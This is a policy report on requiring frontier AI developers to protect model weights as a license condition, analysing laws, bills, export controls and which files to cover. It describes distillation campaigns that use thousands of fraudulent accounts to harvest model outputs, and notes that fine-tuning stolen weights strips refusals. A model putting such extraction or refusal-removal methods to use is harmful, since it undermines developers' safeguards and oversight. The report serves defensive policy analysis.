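# Information security and model weight protection as a condition of a frontier AI license

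## What a security condition on an AI license is

A security condition on an AI license requires a developer to protect its models against theft and tampering in order to get or keep government permission to train or release them. Proposals for such licenses concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which a few companies build at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Governments already require prior permission in banking, air travel, drug manufacturing and power generation. The AI case is unusual because the developer must protect a computer file, which a thief can copy without removing the original.

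### Model weights and what a thief gets

A frontier model is a very large system of equations whose abilities depend on the numbers in them, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over weeks or months of computation on enormous quantities of text and other data, until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, singles out the weights because they combine everything expensive that went into training the model: the computing power, the data and the improvements in technique. Reproducing the weights requires all of these, but someone who copies them needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of the equations), which a thief may be able to infer from the weights.

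Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND cites a reported $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and less than half a cent for generating a thousand tokens of output, or about 750 words. At that price the training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. These figures are old, but the difference in cost is why theft is attractive. Far more people can afford to misuse a frontier model than to create one, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues pointed out in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the white paper that set out the early case for licensing. They added that such models seldom run on consumer hardware, so the most worrying thief is one who has a data center or would pass the file to someone who does.

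American developers have traditionally kept their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sold access over the internet, as Vagle (2026) describes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. This lets them filter requests and answers, look for patterns of misuse, ban accounts and change the model overnight. A stolen copy comes without these controls because the developer operates them separately from the weights. It does keep the model's training to refuse harmful requests, since that training changes the weights. But whoever holds the weights can train them further, a step called fine-tuning, and remove the refusals with a small fraction of the original computing power.

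Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. The file is easy to copy, and a developer that finds and deletes one copy cannot know how many others exist. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that within a week users had posted the file on several websites, against Meta's terms. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly. LLaMA is one, and the other came from the French company Mistral. The LLaMA leak is good evidence that leaked weights cannot be recovered, but it shows little about how hard it is to break into a well-guarded server, because Meta had given out the file itself.

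There is also evidence of demand for model weights. In September 2026, three US security agencies warned that six China-based firms had extracted abilities from American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The firms used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Protecting the weights would not stop distillation, because it doesn't require access to them. But firms that put this much effort into a partial imitation would presumably want the weights too.

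How much a theft matters depends on time. Anderljung and colleagues estimated that in 2023 rivals commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one to two years, and DeepMind had a model stronger than OpenAI's GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it. A thief therefore gains a head start on what others will eventually build anyway. If that pattern holds, good security keeps a dangerous ability in few hands for months or years, but not permanently.

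### Permission before the act

A license is permission that someone must hold before acting. Suppose a developer with weak security plans a large training run. Under a licensing law, an agency first examines the developer's protections and can block the run until they are good enough, whereas the alternatives to licensing all let it begin.

One alternative is a legal duty to protect weights, which a regulator enforces by investigating and fining the developer after a breach. The prospect of a fine gives a company some reason to spend on security. But the company weighs the fine against its own costs, while much of the harm from a stolen model may fall on people who have no dealings with the company. A start-up may also be unable to pay for that harm, and a fine does not recover the stolen weights.

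A government can also write security requirements into its contracts. These bind only those who sign, and the usual remedy for a breach is the loss of the contract. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned early proposal, would extend this method by attaching conditions to federal money that also bind the customers of companies receiving it. A cloud provider selling to the government would then have to pass the rules on to the AI developers renting its machines. The proposal acknowledges that this would still miss some developers, and it recommends new licensing powers as well.

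A published promise is weaker than either. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI each issued a document that matched safety measures, including security, to the abilities of future models. The company that writes such a promise can rewrite it, and it judges its own compliance unless it invites outsiders to do so. RAND raises a related concern that an idiosyncratic view held by one company's security team could have consequences far beyond that company.

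A license does not guarantee that a developer is secure. The agency may misjudge what it inspects, and a developer that was secure in March may have new staff, new software and new weaknesses by October. A security condition that the agency checks only once, when the developer applies, would therefore be nearly useless. The condition has to bind the licensee (the company holding or seeking the license) for as long as the company keeps the weights.

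### How security differs from other licensing criteria

Most of what a license might demand requires somebody to decide how dangerous a model is, which is hard. Anderljung and colleagues described the tests for dangerous abilities as being in the early stages of development, and two years later Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, still called the nature of dangerous model properties murky and contested. Whether an intruder can steal the weights is easier to determine, because a team of hired attackers can try. The result does not depend on whether the model could help a novice build a weapon, and an agency can start checking security before training begins.

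This independence is only partial, because whether a model is secure depends on who is trying to steal it. Protection that stops an amateur may do nothing against a foreign intelligence service, so RAND grades protection in five security levels, each tied to the strongest attacker it would probably stop. To choose a level, an agency has to judge how much harm a stolen copy could do, which reopens the argument about danger. That argument is more manageable here because the agency needs only a rough range of harm and can leave the finer disputes open.

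RAND allows for strong protection by default for potentially risky models that no one has yet assessed and placed in a band. This is sensible because, as Anderljung and colleagues observe, a developer may discover how much protection a model needed only after someone has stolen it. The drawback is that some harmless models get expensive protection.

The second difference is that the rest of the license depends on security. A licensing agency might require a developer to check its customers' identities, watch for misuse, limit fine-tuning, retest the model every few months, and withdraw it if something alarming turns up. All of these measures rely on the developer controlling access to the model. Anderljung and colleagues note in a footnote that a developer can update its restrictions on a model only if the model has not already spread. A developer also cannot monitor what a thief does with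 stolen weights. Security does not depend on the other measures in the same way, since a developer can keep its weights safe without monitoring use at all.

After a theft, a serious attacker would use the stolen copy to avoid the developer's rules, though honest customers would still be bound by them. Safeguards that other people run would also remain, such as the checks that DNA synthesis companies can make on the sequences ordered from them. Security matters most for a model too dangerous to release, because there are no customers to monitor and preventing theft is the only protection. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that the developer keep such a model undeployed, secure it from theft and consider deleting it.

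Protecting model weights from theft serves no purpose once their developer has published them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the company that releases it loses control of it, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A licensing law that required strong protection for a dangerous model but also let its developer publish it would be incoherent, so whoever writes a security condition has to take a position on publication too.

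### The case for licensing and the turn to whole companies

*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim in it. It appeared when the most advanced models still cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Its argument rested on three problems: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model once it is on the market, and models spread quickly. Anderljung and colleagues then set out increasingly strict remedies, starting with industry self-regulation, followed by penalties for breaking mandatory standards, and finally a license that the developer must hold in advance.

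The paper also considered licensing the development of models, a more unusual step than licensing their release. A deployment license would work much like the approval a drug company needs to sell a drug, but a model can be stolen before its developer releases it. Developers also use new models internally and try them out with small groups, which makes it hard to separate development from deployment. A development license could therefore require enough security to protect models from theft. The paper cited two precedents. Experimental aircraft need special certification in the United States before anyone may test them, and a federal program requires laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens to register, keep bad actors away from the pathogens and submit to inspection.

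Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing suitable only for the highest-risk activities, and they warned that imposing it on the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified. They worried that licenses would concentrate power in the companies that got them, that industry would capture the regulator, that governments would abuse their licensing power, and that developers would move abroad. Compliance costs weigh most on small entrants, for whom they suggested subsidies. All these objections apply to a security condition, especially the one about entrants, since a newcomer needs security as strong as an incumbent's if its model is as dangerous. The paper also calls for sufficient and state-of-the-art security measures without working out what either would involve.

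Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposed regulating the developer as a whole, with a trigger such as $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. Earlier proposals had mostly regulated individual models, typically selected by the amount of computation used in training. That measure was becoming a less reliable guide to capability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below the computation threshold in California's best-known AI bill.

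Two of their examples bear directly on security. In the first, a developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and trains strong models of its own. In the second, a developer fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages the systems that keep its work safe. Rules about how a company handles its models would cover neither case. A regulator could try to list the secrets that need protection, but the list might reveal them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), supports the first example. It contrasts weights, which a developer can gather on a few secured servers, with techniques and design know-how, which are scattered through code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

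The Carnegie argument seems right about security, because an intruder breaks into a company, and the same network, staff and buildings may protect several models at once. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a lapse inside a bank can turn a safe product into a dangerous one overnight, whereas a drug on the pharmacy shelf seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does later. Weights are like the bank's product in this respect. The paper places operating licenses of the kind nuclear plants hold at the far end of a range that begins with simple disclosure, but it endorses no point on that range, so it doesn't count as support for licensing. Proponents of a spending trigger admit that it will miss dangerous abilities if they spread to developers that spend less.

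As of December 2026, no US statute requires a license to develop frontier AI, and the June 2026 executive order did not create such a requirement, as the law and policy journal Just Security explains. The federal government has still controlled some releases. It forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market on June 12, as Lee reported in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026). Under government pressure, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

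### The questions a drafter would face

Anyone drafting a security condition has to answer several questions, and most of the answers constrain the next. What do existing laws, bills and export controls already require, and what would a license add? Does the rule cover only finished weights, or also checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code and employees' know-how? Which attacker must the developer be able to stop, and what controls on copies and outgoing data would that take? Defense contractors and nuclear plants have operated under security conditions for decades, but how much of their practice applies to something a thief can copy? Who may access the weights, and when must two people act together?

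The agency needs ways to check compliance and learn of thefts, and it may hold classified warnings that a licensee needs but isn't cleared to read. It may also find that no developer meets the standard when the law takes effect, and then it must either halt the industry or license companies it knows are insecure. The case for making security a condition of the license at all depends on whether the protection delays rivals long enough to justify its cost.

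## What laws, bills and export controls already demand

No American or European law in force in December 2026 lets a government refuse a developer permission to train or release a model because it protects its weights poorly. Several laws do mention weight security, and a handful of bills would go further. A law or bill makes security a condition of a license only if it meets two tests. The government must decide how much security is enough, rather than only have the developer describe what it already does, and the developer must risk losing permission to build or release its model if its security falls short.

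### State laws on disclosure

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, but the law sets no level of protection. A developer can comply by accurately describing modest defenses. If it promises to stop foreign intelligence services and falls short, it risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so it has an incentive to promise cautiously. Publication puts some pressure on developers because customers and journalists can read the framework, but developers have good reason to redact the details those readers would need to judge their defenses.

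New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act both take effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law in December 2025 on terms that brought it close to California's law, and the Illinois law was signed in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, which explains a federal bill discussed below, groups the three as closely related state laws on frontier safety. They require disclosure and reporting, not prior permission.

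The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) wrote a template framework based mainly on the European Union's code for AI developers, and secondarily on SB 53 and developers' published policies. METR warned that it did not consider the template state-of-the-art or believe that it reduced risks to acceptable levels. It also warned that the template might not fully comply with the rules it was based on, so the template doesn't prove that a weak framework would pass. But the warnings suggest that people who know these rules well see a difference between covering the required topics and being secure.

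### The European duty

The EU's AI Act goes further than California's law, which mainly requires developers to describe their security and keep to that description. Article 55 of the Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" (roughly, one capable enough to do harm on a large scale) to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

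The statute leaves "adequate" undefined. Most of the detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show compliance. Signatories set a security goal that states the attackers their protections should stop. The Code lists non-state outsiders, insiders, and other attackers the developer expects, and it tells the developer to take account of what its models can do now and will probably be able to do later. The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services, so the goal covers them only if the developer expects one to attack, though a frontier developer would find it hard to argue in good faith that none is interested in its model. The developer makes that judgment first, and the European Commission can dispute it only afterwards.

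European law doesn't require the Commission's approval before a model goes on the market. The Commission can fine a provider and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so a provider that ignored its security duty could in principle lose the European market. But the Commission would use these powers after release, when a thief may already have had months to copy the weights.

### The Senate bill of 2024

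In December 2024, U.S. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced S.5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It contained both parts of a security condition, a federal standard and a power to stop a release, but failed to connect them.

Section 7 of the bill requires the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defense of civilian networks, to develop or identify cybersecurity standards that safeguard model weights and other sensitive information. The director does this with the National Security Agency, the government's standards institute (NIST) and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI safety. Section 8 requires every covered developer to implement the standards and report on how it has done so. Section 7 doesn't specify an attacker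 to defend against or a level of protection. It also has no deadline, although the bill gives officials one year to write its other standards, such as those for testing models and checking the identity of foreign customers.

Section 5 contains the power to stop a release. A developer that wants to deploy a model must first run an evaluation designed by the government and submit the results. The Under Secretary may then choose to open a review and has 90 days to complete it. The reviewers assess the results and decide whether the developer has done enough to prevent outputs that pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. They must also ensure the developer complies with "any other requirement of this Act", which includes the CISA standards, so weight security is part of the review at this stage.

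The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment only if the model poses insufficiently mitigated risks of those five kinds to national security, so poor information security is not in itself a ground for prohibition. A developer could therefore fail the security check, pass the test of its model's outputs and release the model. Under section 9 it would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance. A company spending billions on development could treat the fine, at most $365 million a year, as a cost of doing business. The bill reserves prison, for up to ten years, for people who knowingly deploy a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited.

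The bill's ground for prohibition seems best read as covering only risks from a model's outputs. An official could try to close this gap by arguing that the ground refers to risks the model poses, without mentioning outputs, and that a model that can help design a pathogen arguably poses more risk when its weights sit on a badly defended server. But everything the bill provides for measuring risk concerns outputs. Under the scoring guide, reviewers check whether the model has safeguards against dangerous outputs, and the baseline for comparison is what a person could do without access to such a model. A developer blocked over its server security would therefore have a strong case in an appeal under the bill.

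The review also comes too late to prevent theft during training or internal use. The bill defines "deploying" a model as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so the review comes after both. The duty to implement the CISA standards starts earlier, since the bill counts anyone who takes steps to begin a training run as a developer. Even that is uncertain, because a covered model must be "accessible to users in the United States", and a model used only by its developer's own staff may not qualify. The bill also doesn't expressly require the developer to wait for the review to finish.

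A drafter could fix these problems with short amendments that add failure to meet the section 7 standards to the grounds for prohibition, delete the requirement that users have access, and require a security review before the training run as well as before release. Winning political support for them might be harder, since the sponsors included a statement that new requirements should not keep new entrants out.

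### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a broad discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with the state laws. A narrower House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), followed in July. At first glance it resembles California's law. It requires a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish and follow a framework that covers how it protects nonpublic weights.

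Section 3 requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days, covering every item on the list, including weights. California has no equivalent. The Under Secretary could perhaps require every large developer to protect against a specified attacker. But Rep. Trahan's office calls the rulemaking authority narrow, and "minimum requirements" might mean only that a framework must cover certain topics. However, the bill defines a framework as the developer's actual protocols for managing catastrophic risk and requires the developer to implement them, which favors the broader reading.

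The bill also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This resembles a license, but the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives no official the power to reject a complete statement on security grounds. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, compared with up to $1 million a day for breaking the rules on frameworks. The very largest developers must also hire independent verifiers to judge whether their protections are adequate, and those verifiers do need an actual license.

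An emergency order could also make security a condition of permission. The Secretary of Commerce may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That includes risk from how a developer stores a model, and an order may depend on whether specified security measures are in place. For example, if intruders had entered the network of a company whose model can help design a biological weapon, the Secretary could bar the company from running the model until it had moved the weights to isolated servers. This condition would apply to one developer and would be short-lived, because a provisional order expires after 45 days at most and a final order lasts 90 days unless the Secretary makes a fresh finding. The harm also has to be imminent and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage,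 so chronically weak security, the normal target of a licensing rule, would seldom qualify.

Section 9 of the July text would also have barred states from placing new obligations on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. Weight security is not on that list, so a state could arguably still have ordered developers to meet a set level of protection, but it could not have required an outside audit to check that they had.

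### The bills and proposals of late 2026

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November 2026, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of three serious frontier bills before Congress and say it would set no binding federal safety standards. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

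Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the bill that would create a true license, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verifiers would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published its outline on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*), and it had become a discussion draft by early December.

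The SAFE draft improves on S.5616 by having evaluators test a model before internal deployment as well as before release. This matters for theft because the government would be involved while the weights were still entirely in the developer's hands. However, Hashim and colleagues report that most of the draft's measures, apart from emergency powers to halt a model, would take effect only after 18 months, which is a serious weakness. Either bill would amount to a security condition only if it made poor protection of the weights a ground for refusal in its own right, which S.5616 failed to do. A power to block "dangerous models" would not necessarily cover poor protection, because a regulator may judge danger by what a model does when somebody uses it.

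Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that another bill in Congress, the American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, 2026, would impose mandatory requirements.

Unlike a bare approval requirement, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal, would have the government decide how much security is enough, but it has no licensing step for commercial models. Within six months, federal agencies and national laboratories would publish hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards at each level, much as the Department of Energy grades nuclear facilities. Federal examiners stationed at the companies would check, among other things, whether the safeguards protect a model from theft. Only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would have to undergo independent testing before deployment, and the proposal's penalties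 apply to companies that conceal or recklessly ignore risks. A developer that openly admitted to weak security would get a bad report from the examiners, but the proposal does not explain what would happen next.

### Export controls on the weights

The federal government has once made permission depend on the security of model weights, but only permission to send them abroad. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control for the first time. The rule required developers to have a license or an exemption to store such weights in another country, and it set security standards for keeping them there. It came closer than any other federal measure to passing both tests. However, it did not apply to a company that trained and ran its models on servers in the United States, where a foreign thief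 would find most of these weights. The Commerce Department announced the rule's rescission in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

Export controls returned in June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a license for particular exports without creating a new general rule. Mills calls it the first direct application of US export controls to model weights. That is right only if one leaves out the earlier Diffusion Rule because nobody had to comply with it. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Mills because researchers had found ways around their safety guardrails.

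That reason has nothing to do with theft. Guardrails limit what a model will do for its users, and a company can have excellent server security and weak guardrails, or the reverse. The letter applied a legal tool designed to control where the weights go to a problem with how the model behaved. It shows that the government can take a model off the market quickly, but on this account it is not an example of the government withholding permission because of poor weight security.

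The table applies the two tests to the measures whose terms are clear enough to classify.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who decides how much security is enough? | Can weak security cost the developer permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; signing the Code is voluntary | The developer first, then the Commission | Only after release |
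| S.5616 | Lapsed | CISA | No, but it can bring fines |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Since revised | Arguably the Commerce Department | Only through an emergency order |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Proposal | Federal agencies | No, for commercial models |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Rescinded | The Commerce Department | Yes, for exports only |

### Whether the United States already licenses models

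President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers and federal agencies to assess models' national security risks. Mills notes that the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before deployment. In practice, however, the government kept Anthropic's two withdrawn models off the market until July 1 and pressed OpenAI into limiting the launch of GPT-5.6. Lee concluded that the country now had a de facto licensing system, and Conner (2026) describes it the same way in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

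Although the order describes participation as voluntary, a company that has watched a competitor lose its best models for almost three weeks has good reason to ask before it releases anything. More recently, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that Schiff's bill would in effect formalize the administration's current approach.

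Critics of the label can point out that no developer has to apply for anything, that the government has intervened in only a few releases, and that sending an export-control letter is legally different from refusing a license. Both sides have the facts roughly right, but they disagree about whether legal form or practical power defines a license. If the test is whether the government can keep a finished model off the market, the United States has something close to licensing. It lacks the other features of a licensing system, such as published criteria, an application, and a way for applicants to contest a refusal under those criteria.

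For weight security, the lack of published criteria matters more than what the arrangement is called. The administration has not released its framework, and Conner says it is still unclear which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Agencies may be privately asking developers about their defenses, and may be making cooperation easier for those with good answers. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is happening, and a start-up planning its first large training run cannot look up how much protection it will need.

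Two of the bills would end this ambiguity in opposite ways. The MONITOR Act would turn the informal practice into a formal approval requirement. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have allowed any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's emergency orders. An export-control letter sent on those grounds would have been unenforceable, and the developer could have challenged it in court.

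## Which assets the rule must protect

A security condition has to state what the developer must protect. "The model" is too vague, because training one frontier model produces dozens or even hundreds of files that contain some version of it, along with code and know-how that would help someone build another. An agency can check that an asset is protected far more easily if the developer can list it and count the copies. Developers can mostly do this for weight files, but not for ideas or for the millions of answers they sell to customers, which a rival can use to train an imitation.

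### Files that contain the weights

The final weights are the easiest case, because they are ready to run and the developer knows exactly which file holds them. Counting the copies is harder, since a popular service runs on many machines at once. A rule that left out final weights would be pointless, so the more likely mistake is to cover every set of weights the developer has ever trained. Guarding an old model costs money without making anyone safer if an equally capable one is free to download.

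Developers save checkpoints regularly so that a hardware failure doesn't destroy weeks of computation. A checkpoint from the last days of a run performs almost as well as the finished model, and a thief with enough chips could complete the training. Checkpoints from before safety training are in one respect worse to lose, because they haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests. A rule that covered only finished models would let a developer keep a recent checkpoint on a poorly guarded research server. The software that creates these files automatically can also list them. But a checkpoint from the first hours of training is nearly useless, and protecting it would slow down researchers for no benefit.

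Fine-tuned versions of a model differ more in how much protection they need. Developers often make an internal version without refusals to test what the model could do if misused, and a thief would want that version most. Customers may order thousands of other fine-tuned versions. Many of these are adapters, small add-on files that hold only the changes to the original weights and do nothing without them. If the rule treated every adapter as a frontier model, the agency would have more entries than it could handle.

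A compressed copy of a model stores each weight less precisely. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. The compressed model performs a little worse, but a thief has a quarter as much data to smuggle out and needs fewer chips to run it. A rule that identifies protected files by a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, would not cover the compressed copy, because changing even one bit changes the fingerprint.

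Cloud companies and some customers also hold copies of the weights on their own premises, and stealing one of these copies is just as useful to a thief. The developer can count them only if each host reports where it keeps them. If the rule covered only the developer's own machines, the developer could comply by moving its weights to a host with worse security. Requiring every host to get a license would cover too many businesses, including landlords who only rent out buildings and electricity. A simpler rule would apply the duty to protect the weights to every copy, wherever it is, and make the licensee responsible for its hosts.

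### How existing texts define the object

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill of July 2026, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter in a frontier model that is adjusted during training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. California's SB 53 uses nearly the same words. Under both, a model is "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, including any later fine-tuning. California's law refers to "unreleased" weights, but a developer that sells access to a model has arguably released it, even though outsiders can't download the weights. The House bill avoids this ambiguity by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

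The threshold leaves a gap for checkpoints. Suppose a training run will take 2 × 10^26 operations. A checkpoint saved 40% of the way through has taken only 8 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. The House bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than the threshold amount, though a court might still treat the checkpoint as part of a frontier model in the making.

The EU's Code of Practice handles this better because it applies security throughout a model's life, until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It also calls for a registry of every device and location that stores the weights. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure of 10^26, which the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule also used.

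Both the Code and the Diffusion Rule exempted models less capable than the best one that anyone could download. This sensibly avoids guarding models that no longer need it, but overall capability is a crude measure. A model fine-tuned on virology could be worse than a freely downloadable model at most tasks but much better at the task that worries the agency.

### When a copy becomes a new model

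A developer needs to know whether a modified model requires the same protection as the original and whether it requires a new evaluation or license. Drafters should answer these questions separately, though they tend to answer them together.

The House bill requires a new review of a model after a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model. An internal version without refusals may never be deployed, so it could escape this definition despite being the most dangerous version the developer has. Under European Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This threshold may be a reasonable way to assign those duties, but it would be a poor security rule because removing a model's refusals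 takes only a tiny fraction of that computation.

The rule should protect fine-tuned and compressed versions of a model in the same way as the original, without requiring a new application. The developer would need a new evaluation only if the change gave the model significantly more dangerous abilities.

Distilled models don't fit this rule. Frontier developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The smaller model's weights aren't copied from the larger one, and its training may use far less computation than any threshold. The agency can only find out whether the smaller model needs protection by testing it.

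A drafter could define the protected asset as any file that contains a substantial part of the weights from a training run planned to exceed 10^26 operations. The definition would apply whoever holds the file, starting when the run is a tenth complete. It would cover altered and compressed forms of the weights, as well as any distilled model that came close to a protected model on the agency's tests of dangerous abilities. Protection would end if the developer lawfully published the weights, or if the agency found that a freely downloadable model matched them on those tests. The one-tenth threshold is a placeholder, and an agency would want evidence about how early in training dangerous abilities appear.

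Suppose a developer spends 2 × 10^26 operations training a model and has twelve related files to account for.

| File | FRONTIER Act, July text | Proposed definition |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint at 2% of the run | Outside | Outside |
| Checkpoint at 40% | Outside | Covered |
| Checkpoint at 90% | Covered | Covered |
| Final weights before safety training | Covered | Covered |
| Internal version without refusals | Covered | Covered |
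| Version that customers use | Covered | Covered |
| Compressed copy of the customer version | Covered | Covered |
| The same compressed copy at a cloud host | Probably covered | Covered |
| A customer's adapter | Probably covered | Outside |
| Small distilled model for phones | Outside | Outside |
| Large distilled model, nearly as able as the original | Outside | Covered |
| Last year's model, which a free model now matches | Covered | Outside |

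Each definition covers eight of the twelve files, so the proposed one isn't obviously more burdensome. It drops the adapter and the outdated model, which are hardly worth stealing, and adds the 40% checkpoint and the large distilled model. But it relies on the agency's tests, which can be wrong, whereas anyone with the training records can check a computation threshold.

### Distillation through normal access

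The rule can do much less when a rival does the distilling. The rival writes a large set of tasks and sends them to the model as a paying customer would. It saves the answers, ideally with the step-by-step reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. It can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts, then train the weaker one to score higher.

Guarding the weights does not stop a rival from copying a model through its responses, because the developer sells those responses. Individual requests also seldom look suspicious. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking its model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst. A single such prompt is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest an attempt to copy the model.

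Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude. MiniMax generated 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model partway through the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. In June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

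Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gives much larger figures. It attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, a period that overlaps with the June accusation, over 23 million to Moonshot, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. Moonshot and DeepSeek also secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers for training.

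Other American developers have reported similar activity. OpenAI wrote to members of the House China committee in February about signs that DeepSeek was still trying to distill American models by new, disguised methods, Defense One (2026) reported. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), calls distillation the core of the six named companies' development strategy.

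This evidence warrants caution. The counts come from the companies that say they are the victims, and SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from a Washington think tank, acknowledges that nobody has independently verified them. The Chinese embassy called the White House's version of the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. The agencies' advisory also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

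It seems well established that distillation happens on a large scale, but how much it helps is less clear. On one capability index that SCSP reproduces, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, before most of the campaigns that Anthropic counted. It then widened to about 9 by November 2025. Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, but this pattern makes it hard to credit distillation with most of China's progress. Asia Times reported that the White House conceded in an April 2026 memo that models distilled this way do not match the original's full performance.

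An imperfect imitation of a model can still be dangerous, and it does not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic says its research found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over.

### What a license could require against distillation

A license can't sensibly require a developer to prevent distillation, because the only sure way to do that is to stop selling access. It could instead require specific measures, such as verifying the identity of suspicious customers, watching for coordinated accounts and hiding the model's raw reasoning. Anthropic already does all of these, and it now has Claude summarize its reasoning so that stolen transcripts are less useful for training.

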